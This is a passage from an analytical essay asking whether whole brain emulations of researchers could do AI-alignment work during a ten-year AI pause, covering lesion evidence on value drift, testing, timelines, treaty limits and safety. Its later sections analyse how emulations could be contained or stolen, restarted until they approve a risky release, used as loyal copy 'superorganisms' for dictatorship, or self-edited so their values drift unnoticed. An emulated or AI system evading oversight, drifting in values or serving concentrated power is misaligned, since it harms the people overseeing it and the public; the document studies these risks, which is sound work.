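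The evidence from single genes is much weaker. The best-known example is COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. One common variant changes a single amino acid in the enzyme. In 2001 Egan and colleagues reported that this variant accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in one type of error on a card-sorting test. When Barnett, Scoriels and Munafò pooled the available studies in 2008, they found little or no association between the variant and most measures of thinking.

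So the COMT evidence does not settle whether a tiny molecular error would change how an emulation thinks. People with either variant have had it since conception, and their brains may have compensated as they grew. An error in an emulation would impose the wrong dopamine settings on a brain that had developed with different ones.

### Intelligence can survive when values change

The most worrying evidence comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps produce emotions such as guilt and compassion. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave 50 short scenarios to six adults with such damage, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The six patients had IQs from 84 to 143, four of them above 100.

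The patients answered normally when the scenario had no moral element or involved only indirect harm. They also rejected plainly selfish acts, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. But in 13 harder dilemmas, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group of people, the patients' odds of approving the harmful act were nearly five times those of the healthy group.

Some moral philosophers would defend approving such an act, so it is not necessarily a mistake. The damage matters for emulation because it seems to have changed these patients' answers while sparing most of the abilities that an intelligence test measures. Earlier studies had found that people with this kind of damage still know the usual social and moral rules, so they could probably describe good behaviour well in an interview.

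According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, patients with this damage also tend to judge an action by its outcome and give too little weight to the person's intention. A safety researcher with this problem might see nothing wrong with a reckless experiment that happened to cause no harm.

Damage to the hippocampus can push moral judgement the other way. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave the same scenarios to five men with severe memory problems but normal reasoning. Their hippocampi were on average only 12 to 17 percent smaller than healthy men's. In the hard dilemmas, they approved 34 percent of the harmful acts, compared with 65 percent for the healthy men, and they mostly explained their answers as gut feelings.

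So a frozen emulation's values might shift simply because it could not form memories. McCormick and colleagues suggest instead that the patients had trouble picturing the scenes and their consequences. A frozen emulation with an accurate hippocampus might still be able to picture them. Five patients are too few to settle the question, but a frozen emulation's moral judgement would need testing even if all its old memories were intact.

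Degenerative diseases show that either ability or values can decline first. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies and found that people with Alzheimer's disease usually kept their aversion to harming others even as their memory and reasoning declined. People with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, which changes personality early on, showed less empathy and became more willing to accept harm. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, patients with this disease were more likely than healthy people to approve even of the plainly selfish acts that all six of Koenigs's patients had rejected. Capitani and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends on which brain networks degenerate rather than on how far cognition declines overall.

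### Would ability or values fail first?

As an emulation becomes less accurate, its research ability would plausibly fail before its values do. Research requires memory, attention, language and reasoning to work together for hours, so an error in any of them could ruin it. Values might withstand more error, since someone who is too tired to do mathematics usually still cares about their family. A badly inaccurate emulation would probably produce nonsense or runaway activity, so nobody would rely on its advice.

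An emulated researcher's values might fail before its reasoning does, because of what crude models leave out. Reasoning depends heavily on the cortex, where random errors may cancel out. Motivation and emotion depend more on dopamine, hormones and small groups of specialised cells, and the minimum standard for an emulation does not require any neuromodulation, such as dopamine signalling.

Some of these cells are very hard to model. Byrnes gives the example of the neurons that release pulses of the hormone oxytocin to make milk flow when a baby suckles. Researchers took about two decades to work out how these neurons synchronise their bursts. Part of the answer was that the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals. A model built on the usual assumptions about neurons would miss this, and might miss similar mechanisms behind feelings that matter more to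 a researcher's values.

Nobody knows which of these arguments is right. But even if values survived emulation more often than ability did, the way people choose which emulations to use would make failures of values more common than failures of ability among the emulations at work. Suppose a project builds 100 versions of an emulation, and that ability survives in half of them and values in 80 percent, independently of each other.

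| | Values survive | Values change |
|---|---|---|
| Ability survives | 40 | 10 |
| Ability fails | 40 | 10 |

The team tests ability and discards the 50 versions that fail. Of the 50 it keeps, 10 have changed values. Every faulty emulation still in use can therefore do the research but no longer wants what the original wanted. If the team also adjusts its models to get better test scores, more of the versions that failed will pass, but the adjustments won't repair their values.

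An emulation whose ability fails first wastes money, but one whose values fail first can produce excellent work for months, so people will naturally give it more responsibility. It could be dangerous without becoming cruel or dishonest. Suppose the original researcher would release an AI system only if the chance of disaster was below one in 10,000, while the copy accepts one in 100. If both correctly estimate the chance at one in 1,000, the original would refuse to release the system and the copy would approve, and a colleague who checked the copy's calculations would find no mistake.

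### What animal emulations could show

Researchers could study the problem in an emulated mouse before anyone emulated a person. They could measure a living mouse's skills, such as finding its way through a maze, and its motivations, such as how hard it works for food or how it cares for its young. After building an emulation that matched both, they could make it cruder one step at a time by simplifying the neurons, removing dopamine or deleting weak synapses, and see whether the skills or the motivations changed first.

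If motivations changed before skills failed in emulated mice, that would be a strong warning for human emulation. The opposite result would be only mildly reassuring, because mice have nothing like a commitment to honest research or an opinion about acceptable risks to strangers. These values presumably depend on language and on parts of the cortex that are much larger in people. Mice also cannot hide their preferences by giving an examiner the answer they think the examiner wants.

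Today's fly models cannot provide even this evidence, because they largely lack internal states such as hunger. A fly emulation that became hungry and then stopped searching for food at the right time would be a useful early step.

### Testing a copy against its original

If the emulation copies a particular person, the builders can compare it with that person. Much of the evidence about the person has to come from before the scan, since scanning destroys the brain.

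One test of an emulation is whether it predicts recordings of the person's brain that its builders held back. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that tests should also cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference, such as switching off certain neurons. Even then, the recordings would not include decisions the person had never faced. Byrnes adds that researchers who do not know what a component is for cannot tell whether their model of it is accurate enough, even when its output roughly matches the data. A small mismatch could be harmless noise or a signal that another part of the brain relies on.

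The person could also write down private memories before the scan and seal the record. Random guessing would answer 20 yes-or-no questions about those memories correctly about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million). A good score would be strong evidence that the scan had captured real memories, provided the answers couldn't be inferred from the model's training data. It would be weak evidence about whether the emulation could form new memories, and weaker evidence about its values, since most of Koenigs's patients had normal scores on general memory tests.

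People who knew the original might notice what these tests miss. A neuropsychologist used interviews and family reports to rate the empathy, embarrassment and guilt of Koenigs's patients. Five of the six received the most severe rating on all three. Relatives of McCormick's patients also noticed changes, such as patients becoming easily overwhelmed.

Friends and colleagues could try to tell the emulation's answers from answers the original recorded before the scan. They would need questions that require judgement, because a language model can imitate someone's style. They would also need to see the emulation under stress, because some symptoms would not show in a pleasant conversation. Koenigs and colleagues note that people with this frontal damage are often emotionally flat but can become unusually angry when someone treats them unfairly.

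However, families usually notice such changes by living with someone for months, and few friends have seen the person decide anything comparable to releasing a dangerous AI system. Some friends and relatives would badly want the emulation to be the person they had lost. Others might blame every difference on the strangeness of life in a computer, which would sometimes be the real cause.

The hardest changes to catch would be slow ones. To look for them, the person could judge a fresh set of research proposals every week for a year before the scan, including weeks when they were tired or ill. This would show how much their judgement normally varied. The builders could then score the emulation by how far it fell outside that range:

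z = |emulation's result − person's average| ÷ person's usual variation

Suppose the person approved 60 percent of borderline proposals on average, and this varied by about 5 percentage points from week to week. An emulation that approved 62 percent would have a z of 0.4, which is unremarkable. If its approval rate then rose by half a point each week, nobody would notice at first. After 30 weeks it would approve 77 percent, giving a z of 3.4, far outside the person's usual range.

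A trial of a few days would miss this drift, so the test would have to last about as long as the work. At human speed, a trial of one working year would take a year of the pause and cost about $80 million in rented chips. The result could still be ambiguous, because living people also change their minds, and the original person would no longer be there to show how they would have changed. A year of ordinary decisions might also include nothing like the rare decision that mattered most.

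Because a frozen emulation's synapses cannot change, its test results would apply to every later copy started from the same saved state, as long as the test questions resembled the work. A learning emulation would be better suited to long research but harder to verify. Each day's work would change it slightly, so good results from January would be weaker evidence by June.

### A generic emulation has no original

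None of these comparisons would work properly for a generic emulation. It would have no private memories to confirm and no old friends who could recognize it. Its builders could compare parts of it with recordings from the people who supplied the data. But those people would differ from one another, and a mixture of their brains might behave like none of them.

The builders could instead check whether its behaviour fell within the normal human range, but that range is so wide that a serious change in one person can go unnoticed. Koenigs's patients approved 70.5 percent of the harmful acts in the hard dilemmas, which was abnormal compared with the healthy people in that study. But healthy men in McCormick and colleagues' study approved 65 percent, and the patients would hardly have stood out among them. The normal range also includes many people whom nobody would trust with a decision about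 dangerous AI.

A generic emulation would also have to learn its values, which could make errors in its emotional circuits more harmful. The review *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* reports that brain damage early in life tends to impair thinking less than later damage does, but impairs social and moral reasoning more. It describes two adults whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was injured before age ten, both of whom lacked empathy and behaved amorally. People injured as adults still know the moral rules they learned earlier, but a generic emulation with faulty emotions might never learn them properly.

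The builders of an emulated researcher would have to judge it by its track record, much as they would a new AI system. They could let it check proofs and perhaps run experiments that others would repeat. They would have little basis for letting it decide whether an AI system was safe to release.

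## How much of this could be finished in ten years?

Ten years would probably be enough to emulate a fly or a young fish, map a mouse's brain and build a brain-trained model of a human. An emulated expert who could learn might take about nine years, but only if money were unlimited and every step worked the first time. That would leave one year to use the emulation, if the pause lasted. One person who helped write the most detailed plan for slowing AI estimates about a 50 percent chance that such a deal would break down or degrade within ten years.

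### Published forecasts

Schons makes the most detailed recent forecasts, based on technological trends and dozens of conversations with experts. He expects small animals to be emulated first, and his forecasts for mice and humans apply only if that succeeds.

| Emulation | Date | Cost | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish | 3–8 years from 2026 | About $100 million | None given |
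| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 times the cost, 10 more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 10 times the cost, 20–50 more years |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic. With his margin of error, the range for the human date runs to the late 2090s. The range is wide partly because biologists could still discover that an accurate model needs hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few. The human forecast is also for a generic emulation rather than a copy of a trained researcher.

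Dalrymple is more hopeful. The dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* opens with Dalrymple's remark that the plan might produce human uploads before 2040, "maybe even faster, given unlimited funding". The organiser later mentions a price of about $500 billion over 15 years, a period that would end in 2038 if counted from 2023.

On these dates, nobody will have mapped a mouse brain by 2028, so Eon's target of a mouse emulation by that year is hard to take seriously. Schons and Dalrymple are more credible, and neither expects a human emulation by 2037. Finishing one within a ten-year pause would therefore need a programme that moved faster than the optimists expect.

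### What money can speed up

Scanning is the easiest part to accelerate, because doubling the number of microscopes halves the time. Dalrymple calculated in 2023 that imaging a human brain in ten years would require about 600,000 microscopes, costing $120 billion. If someone could combine LICONN with optics 56 times faster, about 1,600 microscopes would be enough.

Mass production would lower the price of each microscope. One participant in the dialogue assumed that the price falls by 20 percent each time the total number built doubles. Building 600,000 microscopes takes about 19 doublings, so the last ones would cost about 1.4 percent (0.8¹⁹) as much as the first. Another suggestion in the dialogue is to build six microscopes first, then 60, then 600, so that engineers can find design mistakes while they are still cheap to fix.

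More staff would speed up the tissue work too. A human brain makes about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block needs four or five days of chemical treatment, but only about an hour and a half of a technician's time:

1.2 million × 1.5 hours ÷ 2,000 hours per year = 900 person-years

With enough equipment, 900 technicians could therefore process a brain in a year. Several rounds of staining would take more people. A government could also buy the storage and computing it needed, though it might have to wait for factories to produce the hardware.

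Skilled people are harder to get with money. The field is tiny, and Schons says it depends on knowledge that takes years or decades of hands-on training to gain. The first hundred million dollars would probably do more good than another hundred million added after every experienced person already had a large laboratory.

### What has to happen in order

Money does much less to speed up research that depends on slow biological processes. Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature. To find out whether an emulated mouse remembers a maze as well as a real one after six months, researchers have to wait six months for the real mouse.

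Some steps also depend on the results of earlier ones. A team that scans a human brain before its mouse emulation works may find out too late that it should have labeled another protein. And a mouse emulation cannot learn correctly until someone has worked out how mouse synapses change.

The table gives rough durations for a human emulation that can learn. The emergency programme assumes that a government pays for whatever would save time, including 16,000 fast microscopes for the human scan, and that AI does nearly all the tracing.

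| Step | Large scientific project | Emergency programme | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get imaging, labelling and tracing to work together | 3 years | 2 years | Repeated rounds of chemistry |
| Map a mouse brain | 5 years | 2 years | Building equipment and fixing problems of scale |
| Build a learning mouse emulation and compare it with living mice | 3 years | 2 years | Waiting for the mice to learn and forget |
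| Scan a human brain | 4 years | 1 year | Number of microscopes |
| Trace the neurons and build the emulation | 2 years | 1 year | Working out why early versions fail |
| Test it against records of the original person | 1 year | 1 year | Slow changes take time to appear |
| Total | 18 years | 9 years | |

If the emergency programme started in January 2027, it would finish at the end of 2035. The emulation could then work for one year before a ten-year pause ended.

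Many jobs could start at once. When the organiser of the 2023 dialogue asked how to begin with $1 billion, Dalrymple suggested setting up several teams, each with one concrete problem. Some would test ways to label membrane proteins. Others would build an X-ray facility for brain tissue, grow organoids with many types of human neuron, design robotic assembly lines for microscopes, or finish emulating the worm.

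The work on update rules could also run alongside the mapping. The mouse emulators would not need the rules until 2031, which leaves time to grow at least 16 batches of neurons one after another. The greater danger is that rules measured in a dish would fail in a living mouse, which would stall the mouse emulation and delay everything after it.

Fly and fish emulations could provide an early warning. Schons forecasts that they would be ready between around 2029 and around 2034. The earlier date would leave time to change the plans for the mouse, but by the later date the emergency programme would already have scanned its human.

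The nine-year schedule leaves almost no room for failure. Suppose each of the six steps has an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, independently of the others:

0.8⁶ ≈ 26 percent

An 80 percent chance per step is generous for research this new. At 70 percent per step, the chance of finishing on time falls to about 12 percent. A single delay of more than a year would leave no time for alignment work.

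A team could save a year or two by scanning the human brain before it finished testing the mouse emulation. That risk might be reasonable for a generic emulation, because the team could scan another donor if something went wrong, but it would hardly be reasonable for a copy of a particular researcher.

### What would exist by 2037?

Of the three kinds, a brain-trained human model is the most likely to exist within ten years. Participants in the 2024 workshop on "lo-fi" emulation estimated that one would take seven years and $1–2 billion. If they were right, a project that started in 2027 would finish in 2034 and have three years left to improve the model. The model might predict brain scans and some behaviour very well, but there would be no good reason to expect it to reason like a person about a new problem.

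A frozen human emulation might just be possible in ten years. Its builders could skip the update rules and most of the tests of long-term learning, which might take a year off the emergency schedule. They would still have to map a mouse first or risk scanning a human with an untested method. Only a copy of a trained researcher would be much direct use, and even that copy would work for only minutes at a time.

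A learning emulation of a fly or fish seems likely by 2037. The emergency programme would produce a learning mouse emulation at the end of 2032, while the large scientific project would need 11 years and finish just after the pause ended. A learning human emulation would exist by 2037 only if the emergency programme went almost perfectly. If the programme ran three years late and the pause stayed in force, the human emulation would arrive at the end of 2038, close to Dalrymple's original date.

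### How much would today's AI help?

A strict pause might hold AI at its late-2026 level for ten years. AI systems are already very good at programming and mathematics, and emulation involves plenty of both. The 2023 dialogue ranks the jobs by how soon AI could speed them up:

1. Turning images into wiring maps, which deep learning has substantially accelerated since 2017.
2. Modelling a nervous system's activity from its wiring.
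3. Steering microscopes so that they collect the most useful data with the least light.
4. Designing microscopes and machines that prepare tissue.
5. Planning the factories that make the microscopes, and keeping the machines repaired.

AI could also shorten the search for mistakes. Suppose researchers record the activity of a piece of tissue, scan it and build a model, but the model's activity does not match the recording. The fault could be in the software, the scan or the recording, and teams of AI agents could check all three in parallel. If all three are fine, the model must lack something that the real tissue has. Working out what is missing takes deep knowledge of biology and probably new experiments.

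Sandberg suggested a test, called a "neural pretty printer" in the dialogue, that AI could run almost without people. Researchers would start with an artificial network whose calculations they already understood. Software would turn it into realistic-looking neurons and produce fake microscope images of them. They would then see whether their methods could recover the original network from the images. AI agents could run thousands of these tests before anyone cut into a brain. But the tests could not reveal a biological process that nobody had thought to put into the fake neurons.

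Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process, which has dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work involves handling tissue, and chemistry and physics determine how long that takes.

The large scientific project shows how much this matters. Suppose that 6 of its 18 years go on work that people do entirely on computers, and AI makes that part ten times faster:

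12 + 6 ÷ 10 = 12.6 years

Even infinitely fast software would leave 12 years of physical work. To finish within ten years, the project would also have to do more of the physical work in parallel or need fewer experiments.

AI might help most by reducing the number of experiments. If it chose them well enough for researchers to skip half of the physical work, the total would fall to 6.6 years. That would be very hard, because choosing the right experiments requires some idea of the answer. AI is more likely to manage it for well-defined problems, such as finding a recipe that makes brain tissue swell evenly, than for discovering which unknown process is missing from a model.

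### Which pauses would allow the work?

Proposals to slow AI differ greatly in how much they would help or hinder an emulation project. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announced the scenario, describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown" in which companies reveal everything about their AI models except the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

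Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence until alignment was solved, potentially for decades.

| | AI Futures Project | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in general AI | Continues slowly, then stops at expert level in the mid-2030s | Stops |
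| AI tools for tracing neurons | Allowed, and likely to improve | Probably allowed |
| Large computing clusters | Allowed, and growing | Allowed only at monitored sites |
| Human emulations | No specific rule among its main principles | Would probably need permission |

#### Plan A

Plan A would be better for neuroscience. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors. According to their summary, AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s and then pause at a level that beats top human experts. The pause could continue indefinitely if alignment was still unsolved. AI that good could design experiments and run robotic laboratories, so the physical work might go much faster than it would with today's systems.

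It would also weaken the case for emulated researchers. Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably would not be enough for humans alone to solve alignment, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned human-level AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could do it in a few years. A handful of emulations running at human speed would add very little to that workforce. They would matter mainly if people did not trust the AIs and wanted someone with human values to check their work.

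Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's authors. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its centres as it withdrew, so that neither could use the extra chips to race ahead. Any emulation running in those centres would then stop, and its operators would need a saved copy elsewhere and access to enough older chips to run it.

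#### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI models, so neuroscientists would keep the help they get from AI today.

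These rules would probably allow tracing software. Scher and colleagues say their definition of AI should not cover obviously safe programs such as image recognition, and they would allow exceptions for medical technology. Running a finished tracing program on new images would not count as training.

Brain-trained models could run into the limits. Mineault estimated that a million hours of neural recordings would be equivalent to about a trillion tokens. Training usually takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, so a model with 10 billion parameters would need:

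6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² operations

That would require approval. A model with more than about 170 billion parameters would break the ban unless it received an exception.

Emulations are a harder case. The agreement's definition of AI includes any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition or learning, which seems to cover an emulated person. It defines training as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including by "other search/learning methods". An emulation whose synapses change with experience might therefore be in training for as long as it runs. With five-compartment neurons that fire once per second on average, it would perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second:

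10²² ÷ (3.2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 31,000 seconds, or about 9 hours

10²⁴ ÷ (3.2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or about 36 days

On this reading, an emulated researcher would need inspectors' approval before the end of its first long working day and would become illegal in its sixth week. Its operators could argue that most of the operations only pass signals between neurons, or that biological learning does not "optimise" anything. But they would be unwise to spend $100 billion on a brain map before settling whether the limits apply. The agreement's technical body could grant an exception, but either the United States or China could veto it.

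*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar draft that accompanies the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, could cause problems even earlier. It restricts research into kinds of AI "beyond machine learning", and regulators might decide that this includes emulation. They could then ban the research or allow it under supervision. The draft also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, so an emulation project could not count on better hardware.

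Monitoring could also make an emulation run more slowly. Under the treaty draft, inspectors could limit the speed of the links between chips to prevent secret training. Those links already limit how fast a large brain model can run. Governments that wanted emulated researchers would need to write an exception into the agreement, with its own rules on chips and inspections.

#### Waits of a few months

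A much milder rule might make AI companies wait two or three months before using a strong new model to build the next one. One batch of neurons takes about that long to mature, so such waits would make almost no difference to emulation.

### How long would a pause last?

The essay on Plan A reports a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. Its author also sees about a 20 percent chance that a secret project would overtake the deal or be on course to do so. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, puts the authors' estimate of collapse or serious impairment at roughly 48 percent. Friedman adds that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening at all, while Rodriguez and Cox report 5 to 20 percent.

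A narrower deal would probably end sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A deal that limited chips but allowed research on AI algorithms would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of three each year. Over ten years, it would fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. By then, a project that once needed a large data centre might fit on a few chips, and inspectors would struggle to find it.

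A simple model shows what such risks mean for a ten-year project. Suppose a pause collapses at a constant rate h per year. The chance that it survives for t years is:

P(t) = e^(−ht)

| Collapse rate per year | Chance of surviving ten years | Chance of collapsing during the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 61% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 14% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

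A 50 percent chance of collapse over ten years is equivalent to about 7 percent per year. The real rate would probably change over time. It might be high at first, while governments were still learning to verify the deal, and rise again if a new leader wanted to leave it.

The last column of the table helps show how much finishing sooner would matter. Suppose extra funding would deliver an emulation after nine years instead of ten. That would make a difference only if the pause ended during the tenth year, because an earlier end would be too soon for either date and a later end would leave enough time for both. The chance of the pause ending in that year is less than 4 percent at any of these rates.

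Bigger gains are worth more. At a collapse rate of 7 percent, finishing after seven years instead of ten would help if the pause ended in any of the three years between:

e^(−0.49) − e^(−0.70) ≈ 61% − 50% ≈ 12 percent (before rounding, 11.6 percent)

This assumes an emulation is useful as soon as it exists. If it needed two years to produce anything valuable, the pause would have to last two years longer, and the years that mattered would shift accordingly. A fixed end date would also make delays more damaging. If governments had agreed to resume AI development after ten years, an emulation delayed from year nine to year eleven would lose all the time it would have had to work during the pause.

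Even the emergency programme looks doubtful once its technical and political risks are combined. With an 80 percent chance of success at each step, it had a 26 percent chance of finishing in nine years. At a collapse rate of 7 percent, the pause has a 53 percent chance of lasting that long:

0.26 × 0.53 ≈ 14 percent

Starting before the pause would improve the odds. The first three steps take six of the nine years and involve only tissue samples and mice. If researchers finished them before the pause began, the human scan, construction and testing would take three more years. The pause would have an 81 percent chance of lasting that long. But there may not be time for this. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and a programme that began in January 2027 would have finished only the first step by then.

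## Would it be safe to run emulated researchers?

Running a few emulated researchers would probably be safer than running AI systems much smarter than people, because the first emulations would be slow, expensive and hard to hide. It would be riskier than employing the human researchers themselves, because whoever controlled an emulation could copy it, restart it until it gave the answer they wanted, or edit it to make it smarter. These dangers would exist even if the emulation were an accurate copy of someone trustworthy. A poor copy might also have different values from the original person.

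### Why early emulations might be fairly safe

People have far more experience with human motives than with those of a new AI system. They have dealt with ambition, loyalty and dishonesty for thousands of years, and organisations already guard against misconduct with audits, second signatures and limits on what one person can approve. Colleagues would also have known the original researcher for years.

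The hardware would make an emulation easier to contain, too. One that needs 20,000 chips, drawing about 30 megawatts, cannot escape to a laptop, and inspectors could look for an unauthorised one by its electricity use. Because it would run at roughly human speed, it would have little more time to scheme than the people watching it. Its operators could also forbid it to edit itself, which it would hardly know how to do at first.

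*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. By that reasoning, whether a pause helped or hurt would depend on whether it also limited chip production. If factories kept making AI chips, an emulation finished in the tenth year might have thousands of copies within weeks, whereas with limits on chips the number of copies would grow slowly. The paper suggests more tentatively that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start.

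The main reply is that nobody has tested a human in these conditions. The original researcher earned their good reputation while they had a body, friends, a salary and a boss who could not restart them. That record is good evidence of how a copy would behave in an ordinary office, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave after learning that there were 40 other copies and that someone else decided which of them kept running.

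### Isolation, altered time and pressure

At five times human speed, the 63 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning would feel like more than 13 days to an emulation. A colleague who took an hour to answer a question would seem to take five. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* asks whether emulations should have "time-rate rights", including a right to run in real time so that they can deal normally with people outside. A project racing to finish before a pause ended would be reluctant to grant that right.

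Copies running at the same speed could keep one another company. But they would have the same memories and blind spots, so they might talk one another into a strange conclusion.

Long isolation harms many prisoners' mental health, and a faithful emulation of a person would presumably be vulnerable too. Krzanowski and Krzanowski argue in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* that reproducing all of a brain's functions also reproduces its capacity for mental disorder. Even a perfect copy of a healthy person could therefore become depressed or paranoid months later.

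Operators might deal with this by resetting the emulation. Shulman describes saving an emulation's state regularly, finding the moment when it worked best, and starting a fresh copy from that moment for every short task. Each copy would last only until its task ended. Shulman thinks this might also multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The drawback for safety work is that a researcher who is always fresh and confident never has the doubts that come after a night's sleep.

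Resetting would also let operators apply pressure that the emulation could not remember. Suppose an emulated expert would refuse to approve a risky AI system in 90 percent of conversations. Its operators restart it from the same state 20 times and try a different argument each time. The chance that it approves at least once is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

An emulation's operators could keep restarting it and asking again until it approved, then show the government only that last conversation. A living expert would remember the earlier attempts and probably complain about them. An outside body could prevent this by keeping its own log of every run and telling the emulation how often its operators had already asked.

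### Theft and the power of owners

A thief who copied an emulation could question it, which they couldn't do with stolen documents. They could also test thousands of arguments on the stolen copy, then use the successful ones on the authorised copy. The emulation might never know it had been copied. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes Sandberg's warning that emulations could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying".

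An emulation's size would give some protection against theft. A learning emulation would take up about 3 to 5 petabytes, so copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 28 to 46 days, and a thief would still need thousands of chips to run it. A distilled version would be much easier to steal and hide.

Eckersley and Sandberg think the safety of emulation depends greatly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. In their view, emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but it could destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. They tentatively favour publishing the methods for building emulations, but say openness could be more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. Publishing the software would be very different from publishing a person's scan.

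The legal owners could be a bigger danger than thieves. Rulers need soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. A ruler who had one saved state of a loyal emulation could start as many copies as the hardware allowed, then replace each one after a short shift, before experience changed its loyalties. Shulman thinks a "superorganism", his word for a group of such self-sacrificing copies, could enforce a liberal constitution or create a permanent dictatorship.

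A superorganism might also be harder to deter from war. Ordinary people would see losing 90 percent of their population to retaliation as terrible, but a superorganism could see it as little worse than routine deletion, because it could restore the copies once it had captured or built new hardware.

The same methods could help enforce a pause. Shulman imagines rival powers forming joint teams of emulated inspectors, who would search for violations and could send only short, public messages. After each inspection the team would return to its saved state, so it could not take home any military secrets it had seen. The powers would have to trust the computer that ran the inspectors, which might be as hard as trusting each other.

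None of this could happen on a large scale soon, since all the world's AI chips could probably run only about 1,000 emulations. But even a few copies could give their owner unusual influence. If governments relied on copies of one respected researcher to judge which AI systems were safe, the owner would control who could consult them and who saw their answers. Several institutions would need their own access to the emulation and to records of its answers.

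Choosing the wrong person to copy could also be dangerous. Wiley reports that Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, worried about a single bad actor gaining lasting power through emulation. Careful selection makes this less likely, but someone can behave well for decades partly because they never had the chance to behave badly.

### Editing an emulation to make it smarter

An emulated researcher might have good reasons to want to edit itself. If the pause had two years left and the problem still looked too hard, a better memory could seem well worth a small risk.

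Shulman describes how developers might improve emulations by teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, building the next generation from the best and deleting the rest. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. Most of those changes would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive.

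The tests would measure productivity, but a change that improved it could also damage the emulation's values. Shulman expects competition to push developers into accepting such changes, because anyone who refused would fall behind. At the workshop that Wiley describes, Jaan Tallinn similarly suggested that an emulation might gain some advantage by giving up part of its humanity.

A series of small edits could be harder to resist than one large one. Suppose each edit makes an emulation 10 percent more productive and has a 2 percent chance of changing an important value without anyone noticing. After 30 edits:

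Productivity: 1.1³⁰ ≈ 17 times the original

Chance that at least one value has changed: 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45 percent

The emulation could not reliably check this for itself. If the twelfth edit made it slightly more tolerant of risk, it would judge the thirteenth with that higher tolerance. Its operators could ask an unedited copy to review each change, but that copy might struggle to follow the reasoning of a version 17 times as productive.

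A rule against editing would therefore be valuable, and should be easiest to enforce at the beginning. Early builders would understand too little about the brain to improve it much, and each emulation would run on a large cluster where other people controlled the software. Anyone who wanted a self-improving machine would probably start with ordinary AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told the same workshop that emulation was a terrible way to develop such a machine.

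Inspectors could check a frozen emulation by comparing its file with the original, since every number should be the same. That test would not work on a learning emulation, because its synapses change as it learns. Inspectors would instead have to check that its update rules were the same and that no other program had altered its synapses.

Ordinary repairs would make the rule harder to apply. If an emulation became depressed, its operators might adjust its simulated serotonin, and most people would call that treatment. If they then found that a slightly larger adjustment made the emulation work longer hours, it would be hard to tell treatment from enhancement. A workable rule might ban any change meant to raise output and require independent doctors to approve all others.

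### Emulated researchers compared with AI systems

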